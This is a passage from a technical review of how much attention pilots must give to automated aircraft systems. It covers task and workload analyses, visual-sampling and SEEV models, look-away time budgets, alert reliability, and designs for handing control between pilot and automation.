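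*Task Analysis of the UH-60 Mission and Decision Rules* (Bierbaum, Szabo and Aldrich, 1989) divides the mission of the Black Hawk transport helicopter into 9 phases, 34 distinct segments, 48 functions and 138 tasks. One function, picking up a load on an external sling, takes 243.5 seconds. During that time, the co-pilot takes one second to set the cargo release switch, while the pilot controls altitude and interprets hand signals from outside.

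For each task, the analysts described the demand on vision, hearing, the feel of the controls, thinking and movement, then matched each description to a phrase on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of the scale values came from 20 Black Hawk instructor pilots, who compared the phrases in pairs and chose the one in each pair that meant more work. On the visual scale, noticing that an image has appeared scored 1.0, checking a fixed reading scored 4.0, and continuous scanning or monitoring scored 7.0, the maximum. The instructors therefore rated monitoring as the most demanding visual task, although designers often introduce automation to make the pilot's job easier.

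Hamilton and Bierbaum (1992) applied the method to the Apache in *Operator Workload Predictions for the Revised AH-64A Workload Prediction Model*. Their computer model adds up the ratings for each kind of demand every half second. In one example, a pilot controls the aircraft's attitude (thinking demand 1.0), checks the scene outside (1.0) and transmits a radio message (5.3). The total is 7.3, so one more task with even the lowest thinking demand would take it over the overload threshold of 8.

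The model predicted that, in ideal conditions, neither crew member would have an excessive workload, and that the pilot would have more to do than the co-pilot in most segments. To test the method, Iavecchia and colleagues had asked pilots in a Black Hawk simulator to rate their overall workload from 0 to 100. Hamilton and Bierbaum report correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 between these ratings and the model's predictions. This is good evidence that the method can rank parts of a mission from easy to hard, at least for the Black Hawk.

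Hamilton and Bierbaum set the overload threshold at 8 because no single task can score that high, not because pilots had been shown to fail at that point. They say that nobody has determined where overload falls on the pilots' 0-to-100 scale. The threshold also depends on how the scale is numbered. Continuous scanning (7.0) and noticing an image (1.0) add up to 8, which counts as an overload. If every rating were one point lower, so that the scale ran from 0 to 6, and the threshold were still one point above the maximum, the same two tasks would total 6 against a threshold of 7 and would not count as an overload. The total is therefore better for comparing two cockpit designs than for deciding whether one of them is safe.

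The different kinds of demand may not be separate. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe the prevailing view, multiple resource theory, in which people have separate pools of capacity for seeing, hearing and other functions, so two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a spoken one. They also describe a rival theory by Harold Pashler, in which choosing a response to one task completely blocks choosing a response to another. If Pashler is right, a pilot who is deciding how to answer a controller can't at the same moment decide what to do about a falling airspeed, even though the pilot hears the controller and sees the airspeed. The Army method could miss this conflict, because recognising a signal scores 3.7 for thinking, and recognising two at once scores 7.4, which is within the model's limit.

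### NASA's single-pilot analysis

*A Validated Task Analysis of the Single Pilot Operations Concept* (Wolter and Gore, 2015) analyses a proposal to replace the two-pilot airline crew with one pilot. NASA's Ames Research Center had been studying this proposal in a series of experiments since 2012. Wolter and Gore started from an existing breakdown of the work and revised it for the third experiment, which involved nine "entities" in six scenarios with new automation and procedures. They filled in and refined the tasks by interviewing experts, attending the meetings where NASA designed the experiments, and observing the studies.

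The nine entities show why crossing one pilot off a two-pilot task list isn't enough: someone or something else has to do the missing pilot's work, and the remaining pilot has to coordinate with them. Wolter and Gore therefore recorded who does what in each scenario, so that researchers could assign the tasks differently in later studies. They also defined measures of task count and workload to assess the effect of the change.

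Workload is more useful than the number of tasks for grading attention. Setting four switches counts as four tasks and watching the airspeed throughout an approach counts as one, but watching the airspeed may take far more attention. The interviews and observation are good evidence that the list covers the work in those six scenarios, but they provide much less information about a failure that none of the scenarios included.

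### Turning a task list into an attention requirement

The FAA's advice to classify automation task by task gives the analyst a starting list. A hierarchical analysis can then add the order and timing of the tasks, and the other two methods can add the cues and information the pilot needs. For each task the pilot still supervises, the analyst records five things:

- **Information source:** where the pilot finds out that something is wrong, such as a gauge, the window or the radio.
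- **Rate of change:** how quickly a normal situation can become a dangerous one.
- **Consequence of a miss:** what happens if the pilot doesn't notice in time.
- **Available alert:** whether a warning covers the failure, and whether it comes early enough to be useful.
- **Conflicts:** which other tasks need the same eyes, ears, hands or decisions at the same time.

The first four are usually enough to choose an attention level for a task considered by itself. A slow fuel leak with a clear gauge might need periodic checking. If a dependable alert gave the pilot ten minutes' notice of any leak, the task could drop to on call.

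The flight as a whole needs at least as much attention as its most demanding task. If one task needs continuous watching, the pilot must watch continuously, even if they only need to be on call for every other task. The analyst then uses the conflicts between tasks to decide whether the combined work needs more than this minimum.

### An example with one pilot and a turboprop

The example is a cargo turboprop with one pilot on board. Automation steers the aircraft and controls engine power until the pilot takes over to land. The table covers three moments in the flight: smooth cruise far from other traffic, a descent through busy airspace with several thousand feet left to the next assigned altitude, and a final approach at 1,000 feet, just below the cloud. The aircraft, entries and levels are invented for illustration.

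| Moment | Supervised task | Information source | How fast it can go wrong | If the pilot misses it | Alert | Conflicts with | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Path and autopilot mode | Flight displays | Minutes | Aircraft leaves its route or altitude | Altitude alert | Other visual checks | Periodic checking |
| Cruise | Fuel | Gauges | Many minutes | Diversion or engine failure | Low-fuel light, late | Other visual checks | Periodic checking |
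| Cruise | Weather and ice | Radar, window | Minutes | Storm damage or ice build-up | None | Other visual checks | Periodic checking |
| Cruise | Cabin pressure | Warning horn | Seconds | Pilot loses consciousness | Horn | Everything, once it sounds | On call |
| Cruise | Radio | Headset | At any time | Missed instruction | The call itself | Other decisions | On call |
| Descent | Path and autopilot mode | Flight displays | Minutes | Aircraft passes its assigned altitude | Altitude alert | Lookout, route changes | Periodic checking |
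| Descent | Other aircraft | Window, traffic display | About a minute | Collision | Only for aircraft with transponders | All checks inside the cockpit | Periodic checking |
| Descent | Route changes | Flight management screen | Minutes | Aircraft follows the old route | None for a wrong entry | Lookout, flight displays | Periodic checking |
| Descent | Ice and airspeed | Wings, airspeed display | Minutes | Stall | Stall warning, late | Lookout, route changes | Periodic checking |
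| Descent | Radio | Headset | At any time | Missed instruction | The call itself | Route changes | On call |
| Final | Path and autopilot mode | Approach guidance | Seconds | Aircraft hits the ground short of the runway | Ground warning | Runway lookout | Continuous watching |
| Final | Airspeed and power | Airspeed display | Seconds | Stall near the ground | Stall warning, late | Runway lookout | Continuous watching |
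| Final | Runway | Window | Seconds | Landing on an occupied runway | None | Path, airspeed | Continuous watching |
| Final | Landing gear and flaps | Position indicators | Rarely changes once set | Damage on landing | Gear warning | Path, airspeed | Periodic checking |
| Final | Radio | Headset | At any time | Missed order to go around | The call itself | Decision to land | On call |

In cruise, the minimum attention required is periodic checking, and the combined work doesn't raise that minimum. The three visual checks are minutes apart, which leaves time for paperwork. The pilot must still keep an oxygen mask within reach.

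The minimum attention required during the descent is also periodic checking, since no single task needs more. But the pilot now has four visual tasks, which recur more often and require looking in different places. If a controller changes the route, the pilot may spend half a minute looking at the flight management screen while other checks become due. The flight as a whole therefore needs continuous watching, though this depends on how long each check takes, which an analyst would have to calculate.

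On final approach, three tasks each need continuous watching, two on the instrument panel and one out of the window. On the Army's visual scale, monitoring the instruments and searching the runway would score 7.0 each, for a total of 14 against a threshold of 8. The pilot would alternate between the instruments and the runway, so each would go unwatched part of the time.

Having the pilot fly by hand wouldn't solve this, because it would add another task. In a two-pilot crew, one person can watch the instruments while the other looks for the runway. With one pilot, the designer has to reduce how much the pilot must watch, perhaps by adding an alert that reliably warns of a loss of speed while there is still time to add power. If no alert can do that, the analysis suggests that this approach is too much for one person to supervise safely.

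### What task analysts miss

Two competent analysts could fill in this table differently. One who distrusts the traffic alert, because some aircraft have no transponder, might rate the lookout for other aircraft as continuous watching. Another might add other aircraft to the cruise rows, which leave them out. Published ratings can hide such disagreements. For the Black Hawk, two analysts settled each rating by consensus and experts then reviewed it, but a consensus score doesn't show how far apart the analysts were at first.

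Experts may also fail to mention things they do automatically. According to *Scenario-Based Task Design for Airline Pilot Anticipatory Behaviors*, airline pilots have historically learned to monitor and anticipate informally, from colleagues or experience, so an analyst is unlikely to find all of these habits in a manual. One remedy is to record the work. Shaffer, Hendy and White (1988) based an analysis of Canadian Forces light observation helicopters on cockpit video from actual flights, and sorted the behaviour they could observe by type of activity. Video can show habits a pilot forgot to report, but not what the pilot concluded from a glance at a gauge.

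Even with 688 tasks, the original Apache analysis was incomplete, and Hamilton and Bierbaum had to add some tasks and delete others when they revised it. They separated detailed exchanges between the crew, such as target coordinates, from the simple remarks that go on almost continuously and take little attention. They also separated flying the aircraft from looking outside. The original analysts had combined the two and had to add the flying tasks back in by hand whenever the model interrupted a flying function for a cockpit check.

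Both Army analyses also assume good conditions, with no emergencies or bad weather. Bierbaum, Szabo and Aldrich defend this as a way to find the minimum automation a crew needs, which is reasonable, since a pilot who is overloaded in good conditions certainly needs help. But the analyses don't show that a pilot who copes in good conditions needs no help, because they leave out the faults and emergencies that a supervising pilot is there to handle.

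Accident records can fill some of this gap. *Single Pilot Concept of Operations* examines 47 accidents and 237 incidents involving small jets with one pilot, and adds expert interviews and a survey of 100 airline pilots. An analyst could use such a record to check whether a task list includes the task that went wrong in each case. This works best for aircraft that resemble the ones in the record.

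New automation is harder to check because it can create tasks that nobody has done before. A NASA workshop group on single-pilot operations asked whether moving tasks around might eliminate some and create others that nobody foresaw. As a small example, the original Apache analysis had no task for switching on the helicopter's automatic hover hold because its scenario did not use that feature. The revised version added the task. Pressing the switch is easy to add to the list, but a supervising pilot would also need to check that the hover hold had engaged and notice if the aircraft began to drift.

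## Models of how often a supervisor must look

A task table can show that problems in a turboprop develop over minutes in cruise and within seconds on final approach, but it doesn't show how long the pilot can safely look away. Mathematical models can give an estimate of that time if the analyst can estimate how quickly the situation changes and how quickly the pilot reacts.

### Sampling a moving needle

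A supervisor must look more often at a needle that swings quickly than at one that drifts. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, set out a rule for how often to look, which Senders had borrowed from communications engineering. If the fastest movement in a signal repeats *f* times per second, an observer who takes evenly spaced readings at least 2*f* times per second can reconstruct the signal. A needle whose fastest swings take five seconds (*f* = 0.2) therefore needs a look every 2.5 seconds.

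The length of each look depends on how precise the reading has to be:

time per look = K × log₂(A / E) + C

Here A is the typical size of the needle's movements, E is the error the observer can accept, K is the time a person takes to absorb one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes. Senders and colleagues thought 0.2 seconds was a reasonable value for K. With that value, halving the acceptable error would add 0.2 seconds to each look. Multiplying the time per look by 2*f* gives the share of the observer's time the dial takes up. If the shares for a whole panel add up to more than 1, nobody can read it properly.

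In earlier studies, an average look at an instrument took about 0.4 seconds, including the move from the previous one, so an observer could make at most 2.5 looks per second. The researchers built a panel of six dials that together required 2.4 looks per second. Observers pressed a switch whenever a needle passed a limit, and after about ten hours of practice a camera filmed their eyes. The table gives the averages for the three observers with usable film. The averages are corrected for consecutive looks at the same dial, because film can't show them separately.

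| Fastest movement (cycles per second) | Looks per minute by the rule | Looks per minute observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 58 | 49 |
| 0.32 | 38 | 36 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 25 |
| 0.12 | 14 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 13 |

The rule correctly ranks the dials by how often observers looked at them and is close for the middle ones, but observers looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the rule required. One likely reason is that they forgot the last reading. The rule allows for the needle moving since the last look, but not for forgetting. The researchers also suspected that their signals were too predictable and not equally strong. In Senders' 1954 experiment, the number of looks had risen with signal speed slightly more steeply than the rule predicts, so the mismatch in the later experiment may not be general.

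An equipment fault left one observer's fastest dial without a signal. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 5 times in the fourth and not at all in the tenth. Ignoring a dead dial makes sense, but a display that automation holds steady for hours looks much the same. This was only one person, though she behaved as Bainbridge would have predicted.

The rule assumes that the observer wants to follow every movement of the needle. A pilot usually wants to know only whether a reading is about to pass a limit, and then the time until the next look should depend on the last reading. Senders and colleagues worked this out for a signal that varies randomly around a target. If the last reading was Y away from the target, the next look is due when

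ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = limit

The symbol σ is the signal's standard deviation, and n sets the risk the pilot accepts. The correlation ρ between the last reading and the present value starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as time passes. Suppose airspeed has a standard deviation of 5 knots, the limit is 10 knots below target, and ρ decays exponentially with a time constant of 30 seconds. Suppose also that the pilot accepts a 1% chance that the speed is already past the limit at the next look. If the speed is exactly on target, the pilot can wait about 20 seconds before looking again. If it is 5 knots slow, the pilot should look again after about 4 seconds.

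Instruments also affect one another, which could reduce the number of looks a pilot needs. The researchers tested this with two dials whose readings had a correlation of 0.9. The observers spent only slightly less time on the pair, and only one of the five noticed that the dials were related. The researchers expected experienced pilots to do better, because an aircraft's instruments are linked for physical reasons that pilots understand.

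### Predicting where pilots look

Christopher Wickens and his collaborators extended Senders' work with a model called SEEV, after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly a display stands out, effort is the cost of moving the eyes or head to it, expectancy is how often the pilot expects it to change, and value is how much the information matters to the task. The usual formula scores each part of the cockpit:

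P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

The capital letters are the four factors, and the small letters are weights that the modeller chooses. Dividing each area's score by the total gives the share of looks that area should attract.

For example, suppose all the weights are 1 and three instruments have the following invented scores. The airspeed display scores 2 for salience, 0 for effort, 3 for expectancy and 3 for value, for a total of 8. A heading display scores 1, 0, 2 and 1, for a total of 4. A fuel gauge on a side panel scores 1, 2, 1 and 3, for a total of 3, because effort is subtracted. The fuel gauge has 3 of the 15 points, so it gets 20% of the looks. Moving it next to the airspeed display would remove the effort and raise its share to 29%.

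Expectancy and value are good reasons to look at something, while salience and effort can lead a pilot to look at the wrong thing. A modeller who leaves out the last two estimates where an ideal supervisor would look, which is closer to required attention. Some versions of the formula multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. The product is then zero for a display that the pilot never expects to change, however important a change would be.

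SEEV has predicted pilots' gaze fairly well. In a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit, the correlation between predicted and observed distributions of pilots' attention was 0.85. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe how NASA's MIDAS simulation uses SEEV to direct a simulated operator's gaze. *A Real-Time Measurement Model of Attention-Allocation Level* (2024) uses SEEV to help measure the actual attention of 20 pilots in a simple cockpit simulator, with one or two pilots at a time.

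A pilot can give a display the right share of attention and still leave it unchecked for dangerously long. Spending 20% of the time on airspeed could mean looking for one second in every five, or for 12 seconds followed by 48 seconds without looking. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe the time between looks at the same display as a more useful measure for a supervisor. They also warn that a pilot can look at a display without understanding it. A model could therefore predict every look correctly and still miss a pilot's failure to understand. In one experiment they cite, a 747 was in a mode that would stop it from descending at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was active beforehand. Of the other 16, nine looked at the wrong mode on the display and did nothing about it.

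N-SEEV, an extension of SEEV, predicts whether a pilot will notice an unexpected event. It uses SEEV to estimate where the pilot is probably looking when the event happens, then estimates the chance of noticing the event from there. A small change of wording on the mode display is easy to miss when the pilot is reading a chart, because it is inconspicuous, unexpected and away from the centre of vision. The developers compared the model with miss rates pooled from 25 studies in realistic cockpit simulators, grouped by factors such as the phase of flight and whether pilots expected the event. Pooled rates are a reasonable test of whether a model identifies the conditions in which pilots miss things, but they can't show whether a particular pilot will miss the next event.

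### A time budget for looking away

Senders' model deals with normal variation around a target. A failed autothrottle, however, won't bring the speed back to its target, so for faults the look-away interval must be based on the time available to correct them.

Let W be the response window, and let R be the re-engagement time plus the time needed to act. In the worst case, the fault starts just as the pilot looks away. The time until the pilot looks back, plus R, must be no longer than W. Without an alert, therefore:

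longest look-away interval = W − R

The table applies this to the turboprop, assuming an urgent fault in each phase. The values of W and R are invented.

| Phase | W | R | Longest look-away interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final approach | 6 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| Descent | 30 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Cruise | 300 s | 60 s | 240 s |

The window in cruise is 50 times as long as on approach, but the look-away interval is 240 times as long, because R uses up most of the window on approach. This also makes the approach interval very sensitive to errors in R. If R were 20% longer than estimated, the interval would fall only from 240 to 228 seconds in cruise, but to zero on approach. Even constant watching would then not be enough, and automation would have to correct the fault.

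The budget can also show whether a pilot has time for several tasks together. On final approach, the pilot has to watch the path, the airspeed and the runway. If each look took 0.4 seconds, each of the three would go unwatched for 0.8 seconds while the pilot looked at the other two, just within the one-second limit. But searching a runway for obstacles probably takes longer than reading a dial. If it took a full second, the path and the airspeed would each go unwatched for 1.4 seconds, which is too long. During the descent, a pilot who needs 30 seconds to enter a new route would have to break off at least once to check everything else.

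This calculation assumes that a fault is visible as soon as it starts. When the autopilot trims against ice and keeps the aircraft level, a pilot who looks early sees nothing wrong, so the time the fault stays hidden must also be subtracted from the window. If ice went unseen for the first 200 seconds of a 300-second window, the look-away interval in cruise would be 40 seconds instead of 240.

### How an alert changes the budget

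A reliable alert can remove the need to look, because the pilot no longer has to find the fault. The only condition is that the alert's delay plus R not exceed W. The alert would have to sound within one second of the start of the fault on approach and within four minutes in cruise.

Any alert can miss a fault, so the pilot may still need to look. Suppose a certain fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of cruise, and the designer will accept one uncorrected fault in 2 million hours. An alert that misses 1 fault in 1,000 leaves one unannounced fault in 10 million hours, so the pilot doesn't need to look at all. If the alert misses 1 in 100, it leaves one unannounced fault in a million hours, and the pilot has to catch half of them.

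A fault can begin at any point between two looks, and the pilot catches it only if the next look comes within W − R of its start. If looks are further apart than this, the chance of catching the fault is W − R divided by the time between looks. In cruise, where W − R is 240 seconds, a pilot who looks every 480 seconds has a one in two chance of catching it.

| Faults the alert misses | The pilot must catch | Time between looks |
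|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | No looks needed |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 480 s |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 253 s |
| All (no alert) | 99.5% | 241 s |

In this example, an alert that catches nine faults out of ten lengthens the time between looks by only 12 seconds. A designer therefore needs to know an alert's miss rate before using it to justify moving a task from "periodic checking" to "on call".

Even these figures may be too favourable, because they assume that a missed alert doesn't affect the pilot's chance of seeing the fault. If the same failed sensor feeds both the alert and the gauge, looking at the gauge won't help. A pilot who is supposed to check every eight minutes might also well stop checking if the alert almost always catches the fault. Sato and colleagues cite an experiment in a simple flight simulator in which automation with consistently high reliability made people complacent.

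### Simulating how busy the pilot is

The time budget assumes that the pilot is free to look whenever a look is due. Simulations can test this assumption by generating a flight's events, such as radio calls, checks and failures, in order and giving each one a duration. If the simulated pilot is still busy with one task, the next one waits. Researchers estimate workload from utilization, which is the time spent on tasks divided by the time available.

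Cummings, Ryan and Stimpson (2016), in *Assessing Pilot Workload in Single-Pilot Operations with Advanced Autonomy*, built a simulation of this kind, the Pilot-Autonomy Workload Simulation. It modelled point-to-point flights with a single pilot and advanced automation, some normal and some with problems. The pilot's workload varied considerably with the phase of flight and with what went wrong. They concluded that advanced automation could be critical when workload peaks but that pilots don't need it to reduce their workload in quiet phases. These initial results depend on the tasks and durations the researchers put into the model, but they suggest that average workload over a whole flight is a poor guide to how much help a pilot needs.

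Delays also grow faster than utilization. Senders and colleagues had proposed treating attention as a queue in which each source of information waits its turn. If tasks arrive at random and each takes 10 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 5 seconds for a pilot who is busy half the time, 20 seconds at 80% utilization, and 45 seconds at 90%. For a pilot who is busy 80% of the time during the descent, the average wait would therefore use up the whole 20-second look-away interval. Pilots can deal with urgent tasks first, but only if they know which tasks are urgent, and a fault without an alert gives them no reason to move it up the queue.

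A simulation that counts only tasks with a clear beginning and end leaves out monitoring. One solution is to enter each required look as a task. During the descent, four two-second checks repeated every 20 seconds would take up 40% of the pilot's time, not counting radio calls.

The simulation tool IMPRINT uses the Army's ratings of how demanding each task is. Lampazzi and Pankok (2022), in *Task Analysis and Predictive Workload Modeling for Autonomous Aircraft*, used it to divide the work of a two-pilot aircraft between one pilot and an autonomous flight control system. Such a model can be wrong if it reduces the pilot's workload as soon as automation takes over a task, because in three experiments with 40 people each, workload stayed higher for a while after control of a task passed between person and machine.

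Simulations let engineers study an aircraft that hasn't been built yet, without recruiting pilots. *Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) lists this as one of the main advantages of simulations over tests with people. The report, written for the FAA, reviews 187 references on models of pilot performance. It recommends further testing of the models against real performance, especially those that combine several aspects of it, such as workload and situation awareness.

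### Bored, tired and surprised pilots

Like the Army's workload analyses, these models are more reliable for showing that a job demands too much attention than for showing that a pilot can manage it. A job that is within the calculated limit may still be too much for a pilot who is bored, tired or surprised.

A bored pilot may look at the right display at the right moment while thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman cite research in which pilots' minds wandered while monitoring, although the pilots could sometimes suppress this when they expected the monitoring to be short and important. This suggests that mind-wandering may be less of a problem on approach than in cruise, which requires hours of monitoring. Low utilization can therefore be a problem too. Wang and Pinto note evidence that performance gets worse when workload is low, but most workload simulations are designed to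 find overload.

Fatigue and stress can narrow a pilot's attention to whatever seems central. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which a pilot, probably disoriented, kept pushing the nose down while a warning called out "terrain", in some cases for as long as 10 seconds. A calculation that counts only missed alerts would count these cases as successes because the alert worked, even though the pilot did not respond to it.

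R may also grow with time spent out of the loop, in which case the simple budget would allow too much time between looks. Suppose R in cruise rises from 60 seconds to 180 seconds after two uneventful hours. The longest look-away interval then falls from 240 seconds to 120, so the pilot would need to look twice as often, even though looking would seem less necessary by then. If R reached 300 seconds, the pilot could not correct the fault in time even if they noticed it immediately.

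The evidence for this growth is indirect. Sato and colleagues describe an experiment in which people recovered from an automation failure more slowly when the automation had been doing more of the work. The experiment compared levels of automation, so it doesn't show how R changes from hour to hour. Other experiments have measured re-engagement times in various conditions, but a designer who wants to allow four minutes between looks late in a long cruise needs a value of R measured at that stage. A value from the first ten minutes of a simulator session could be far too short.

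## Specifying transitions between attention levels

A pilot who needs three minutes to re-engage after a quiet cruise can't start watching closely the moment the descent begins. The designer has to decide beforehand when to alert the pilot, how to tell that the pilot is ready, and what the aircraft does if the pilot doesn't respond. The designer can specify these decisions by treating each attention level as a state and each permitted change as a rule for moving between states.

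### What a transition rule contains

A complete rule has five parts:

- **Trigger:** the event that starts the change, such as coming within five minutes of the planned descent.
- **Condition:** what must be true first, such as the pilot having checked the new altitude.
- **Time allowed:** how long the pilot has to make the change.
- **Confirmation:** evidence that the pilot is now giving the new level of attention.
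- **Fallback:** what the aircraft does without that evidence, such as staying at cruise altitude.

The system must also record separately the attention a task requires, the attention the pilot has confirmed, and who controls the task. If an airspeed sensor fails, the required attention rises at once, but the pilot may still be reading a chart. A single label of "continuous watching" would not show whether the pilot had started watching.

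Engineers can check rules in this form before anyone flies with them. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe two common kinds of requirement, that something bad never happens and that something good eventually happens. For the turboprop, these might be that the aircraft never starts its descent without a confirmed pilot, and that every alert eventually leads to a confirmation or a fallback. Software can then search a model of the system for any sequence of events that breaks either requirement. If it finds none, that result holds only for the model. For example, if the model assumes that pressing a button proves the pilot is alert, the search will miss cases where a pilot presses it while half asleep.

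Confirmation is therefore the hardest part to get right. In an example from Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, a car on an automated highway shows a short message and hands over control as soon as the driver uses the pedals and steering. Using them shows that the driver's hands and feet are in place, but not that the driver has seen a lorry ahead. A pilot could instead confirm by stating the active autopilot mode and the next altitude, which is hard to do without checking them.

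### Why raising attention is harder than lowering it

The system can announce a planned change in attention level in advance because the change follows from the flight plan. Unplanned changes result from events such as a fault, a storm or a new instruction from a controller. Either kind can raise or lower the attention required.

Reducing attention late only means the pilot monitors for longer than necessary, so the reduction can start as soon as its conditions hold. Raising it late leaves the aircraft without the monitoring it needs. The first alert has to come early enough to leave time for the pilot to re-engage, for a second alert if the first one fails, and for the aircraft to carry out the fallback. If these take 60, 30 and 30 seconds, the alert must sound at least two minutes before the descent.

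When the need for attention rises unexpectedly, the pilot gets no advance notice, so the designer has to limit how far the pilot's attention can fall beforehand. If the worst likely fault leaves 60 seconds to re-engage, the pilot can't take a nap that needs three minutes to recover from, even on a calm flight.

Raising attention doesn't always mean handing over control. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, compare two responses to a severe fault such as damage to the control surfaces. They point out that current autopilots disengage when they become ineffective, which may bring the pilot back at the worst possible time. They propose an earlier trigger based on how much control is left:

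remaining capacity = 1 − (size of the control input / largest possible input)

An autopilot already using 70% of the available elevator movement has 30% of its control capacity left. In one scheme, the pilot monitors this remaining capacity and takes over when it gets too low. In the other, the autopilot keeps flying while the pilot assesses the fault and gives it two settings that help it cope. The pilot's attention rises in both schemes, but the pilot takes control only in the first. A measure like this could also reveal ice building up on an aircraft, because the remaining capacity would shrink while the aircraft still flew level.

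### Contracts the pilot agrees in advance

The Cognitive Cockpit was a UK Ministry of Defence project to help fast-jet pilots. Taylor, Brown and Dickson explain in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* that researchers had long wanted a system that would take control if a pilot blacked out or became disoriented, but pilots were wary of anything that overrode their authority. The project developed PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), in which the pilot agrees beforehand what the computer may do in each task.

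| PACT level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| 1, at call | Advise if asked | Asks for advice and performs the task |
| 2, advisory | Offer advice | Accepts or rejects it |
| 3, in support | Advise, then act if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4, direct support | Act unless stopped | Can revoke the action |
| 5, automatic | Act by itself | Can interrupt |

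The pilot can start a change before or during the flight, using buttons on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or speech. The computer can also start one, but only under rules the pilot has already accepted. In one example, the release of chaff, which confuses enemy radar, is normally at level 5. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the contract allows the level to drop, but only to 4, 2 or 0. PACT levels measure authority, but a drop like this also raises the attention the task requires, because the pilot has a decision to make.

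Taylor and colleagues apply the contracts to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. Such disorientation accounted for 20.2% of the US Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000. The proposed system would combine signals such as the pilot's gaze, heart rate and brain activity with the aircraft's state and the mission plan.

The signals from the pilot would be weakest in the most dangerous case, where the pilot doesn't realise anything is wrong. Such a pilot may be reading a map, with a normal pulse, while the aircraft noses down. The aircraft's unexpected movement therefore has to trigger the transition. The computer would raise its help with flight control from level 1 to 2, so that it offers advice, and its protection against hitting the ground from level 2 to 3.

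If the pilot knows about the disorientation but can't overcome it, recovery of the aircraft would rise from level 3 to level 4. At level 3 the computer needs the pilot's authorisation to recover the aircraft, which an unconscious pilot can't give. At level 4 it can proceed without a response.

The project demonstrated its decision aids in a demanding simulated mission with threats to avoid. The responses to disorientation are a well-developed proposal based on analysis and a storyboard walkthrough, but there is no evidence yet that they would save a disoriented pilot.

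### Tight and loose reins

In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) used the relationship between horse and rider as a guide for designing automated vehicles. A rider can hold the reins tightly and direct the horse's movements, or loosen them and let it follow the path. Goodrich and Flemisch, in *A Design and Interaction Concept for Aircraft with Variable Autonomy*, compare this metaphor to the computer "desktop", which also relies on a familiar idea.

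The aircraft version is called H-mode. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System* describes a range that runs from assisted hand flying to something like following a programmed route, and includes actions that the automation starts itself. The pilot manages the whole range through one set of controls, similar to those for hand flying. In the metaphor, the pilot tightens or loosens the reins. When the automation starts a manoeuvre, as a horse might step around a hole, this doesn't by itself change how closely the pilot is directing the aircraft.

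A gradual change could avoid the sudden return of control that worries Eraslan and colleagues, but it has no obvious point at which to apply a rule. A designer would still have to decide how loose the reins may be at 500 feet, and what happens if the pilot loosens them further. The reins also show how much the pilot is directing the aircraft, which is only weakly related to attention. A rider might let the reins go slack to watch the path ahead or to look at the view.

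### Asking a question before the deadline

In the Autonomy Degradation Workspace, a design from air traffic management, the automation starts the exchange when it reaches a limit on what it may decide alone. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, gives the example of two aircraft whose paths will cross too closely. Turning one of them slightly right would be most efficient, but it would take that aircraft nearer to the next controller's airspace than the rules allow. A left turn is permitted but longer.

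The automation reports how much closer to the boundary a turn would take the aircraft and that it has found no conflicting traffic there, then asks whether this is acceptable. The controller only has to decide whether to seek permission from the neighbouring controller. If the automation instead asked, "Should I turn left or right?", the controller would have to work out the whole traffic situation before answering. The automation carries out the turn either way, so attention changes without a handover.

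Suppose the automation needs an answer from the controller by 12:09, and the controller needs at least one minute to think. The automation must then ask by 12:08. The situation may change after a question that comes too early, so the designer or the controller also sets an earliest time, say 12:04. Within those four minutes, the automation uses the controller's gaze and activity to look for a quiet moment to ask. If it doesn't find one, it turns the aircraft left without asking. It also turns left if the controller doesn't reply.

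Not responding therefore only adds some extra distance, and Nylin and colleagues restrict the design to situations like this. They leave critical cases to alarms and backup systems. A pilot could use the same arrangement to approve a shorter route, but it wouldn't work for a loss of airspeed on final approach, where the aircraft can't follow a second-best plan until the pilot has time to respond.

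Nylin and colleagues argue that the controller wouldn't need to monitor the automation, because it would alert them when it needed help. This holds only if the automation can detect when it has reached its limits, which Pritchett says most automation can't do. The demonstration couldn't test whether automation could do this, because no such automation existed and the researchers scripted the decisions in a traffic simulator.

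### Markov models of a supervised aircraft

Someone must choose the triggers and times for these designs. A Markov decision process, a mathematical model, can help with that choice when results are uncertain. Its state contains all the information used to predict what comes next. Each action available in that state has a probability of leading to each possible next state, and the results are scored with rewards or penalties. A policy assigns an action to every state, and a computer can find the policy with the best expected total score.

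*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche et al., 2015) models a drone that photographs points on a road network. The drone does most of the flying, while the operator steers the camera and picks the road at some checkpoints. The model's state includes the drone's position, the operator's workload and the number of camera tasks completed. The actions are the roads the drone can take, and the penalties include time and flights through restricted zones.

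Fatigue depends on the number of tasks the operator has done. In one version, the operator gets a good picture on 90% of attempts at low workload and 80% at high workload, and the two workload levels are equally likely. After ten tasks, these success rates fall to 70% of their original values. A fresh operator therefore needs an average of about 1.2 attempts per good picture and a tired one about 1.7, and the drone has to circle again for each extra attempt.

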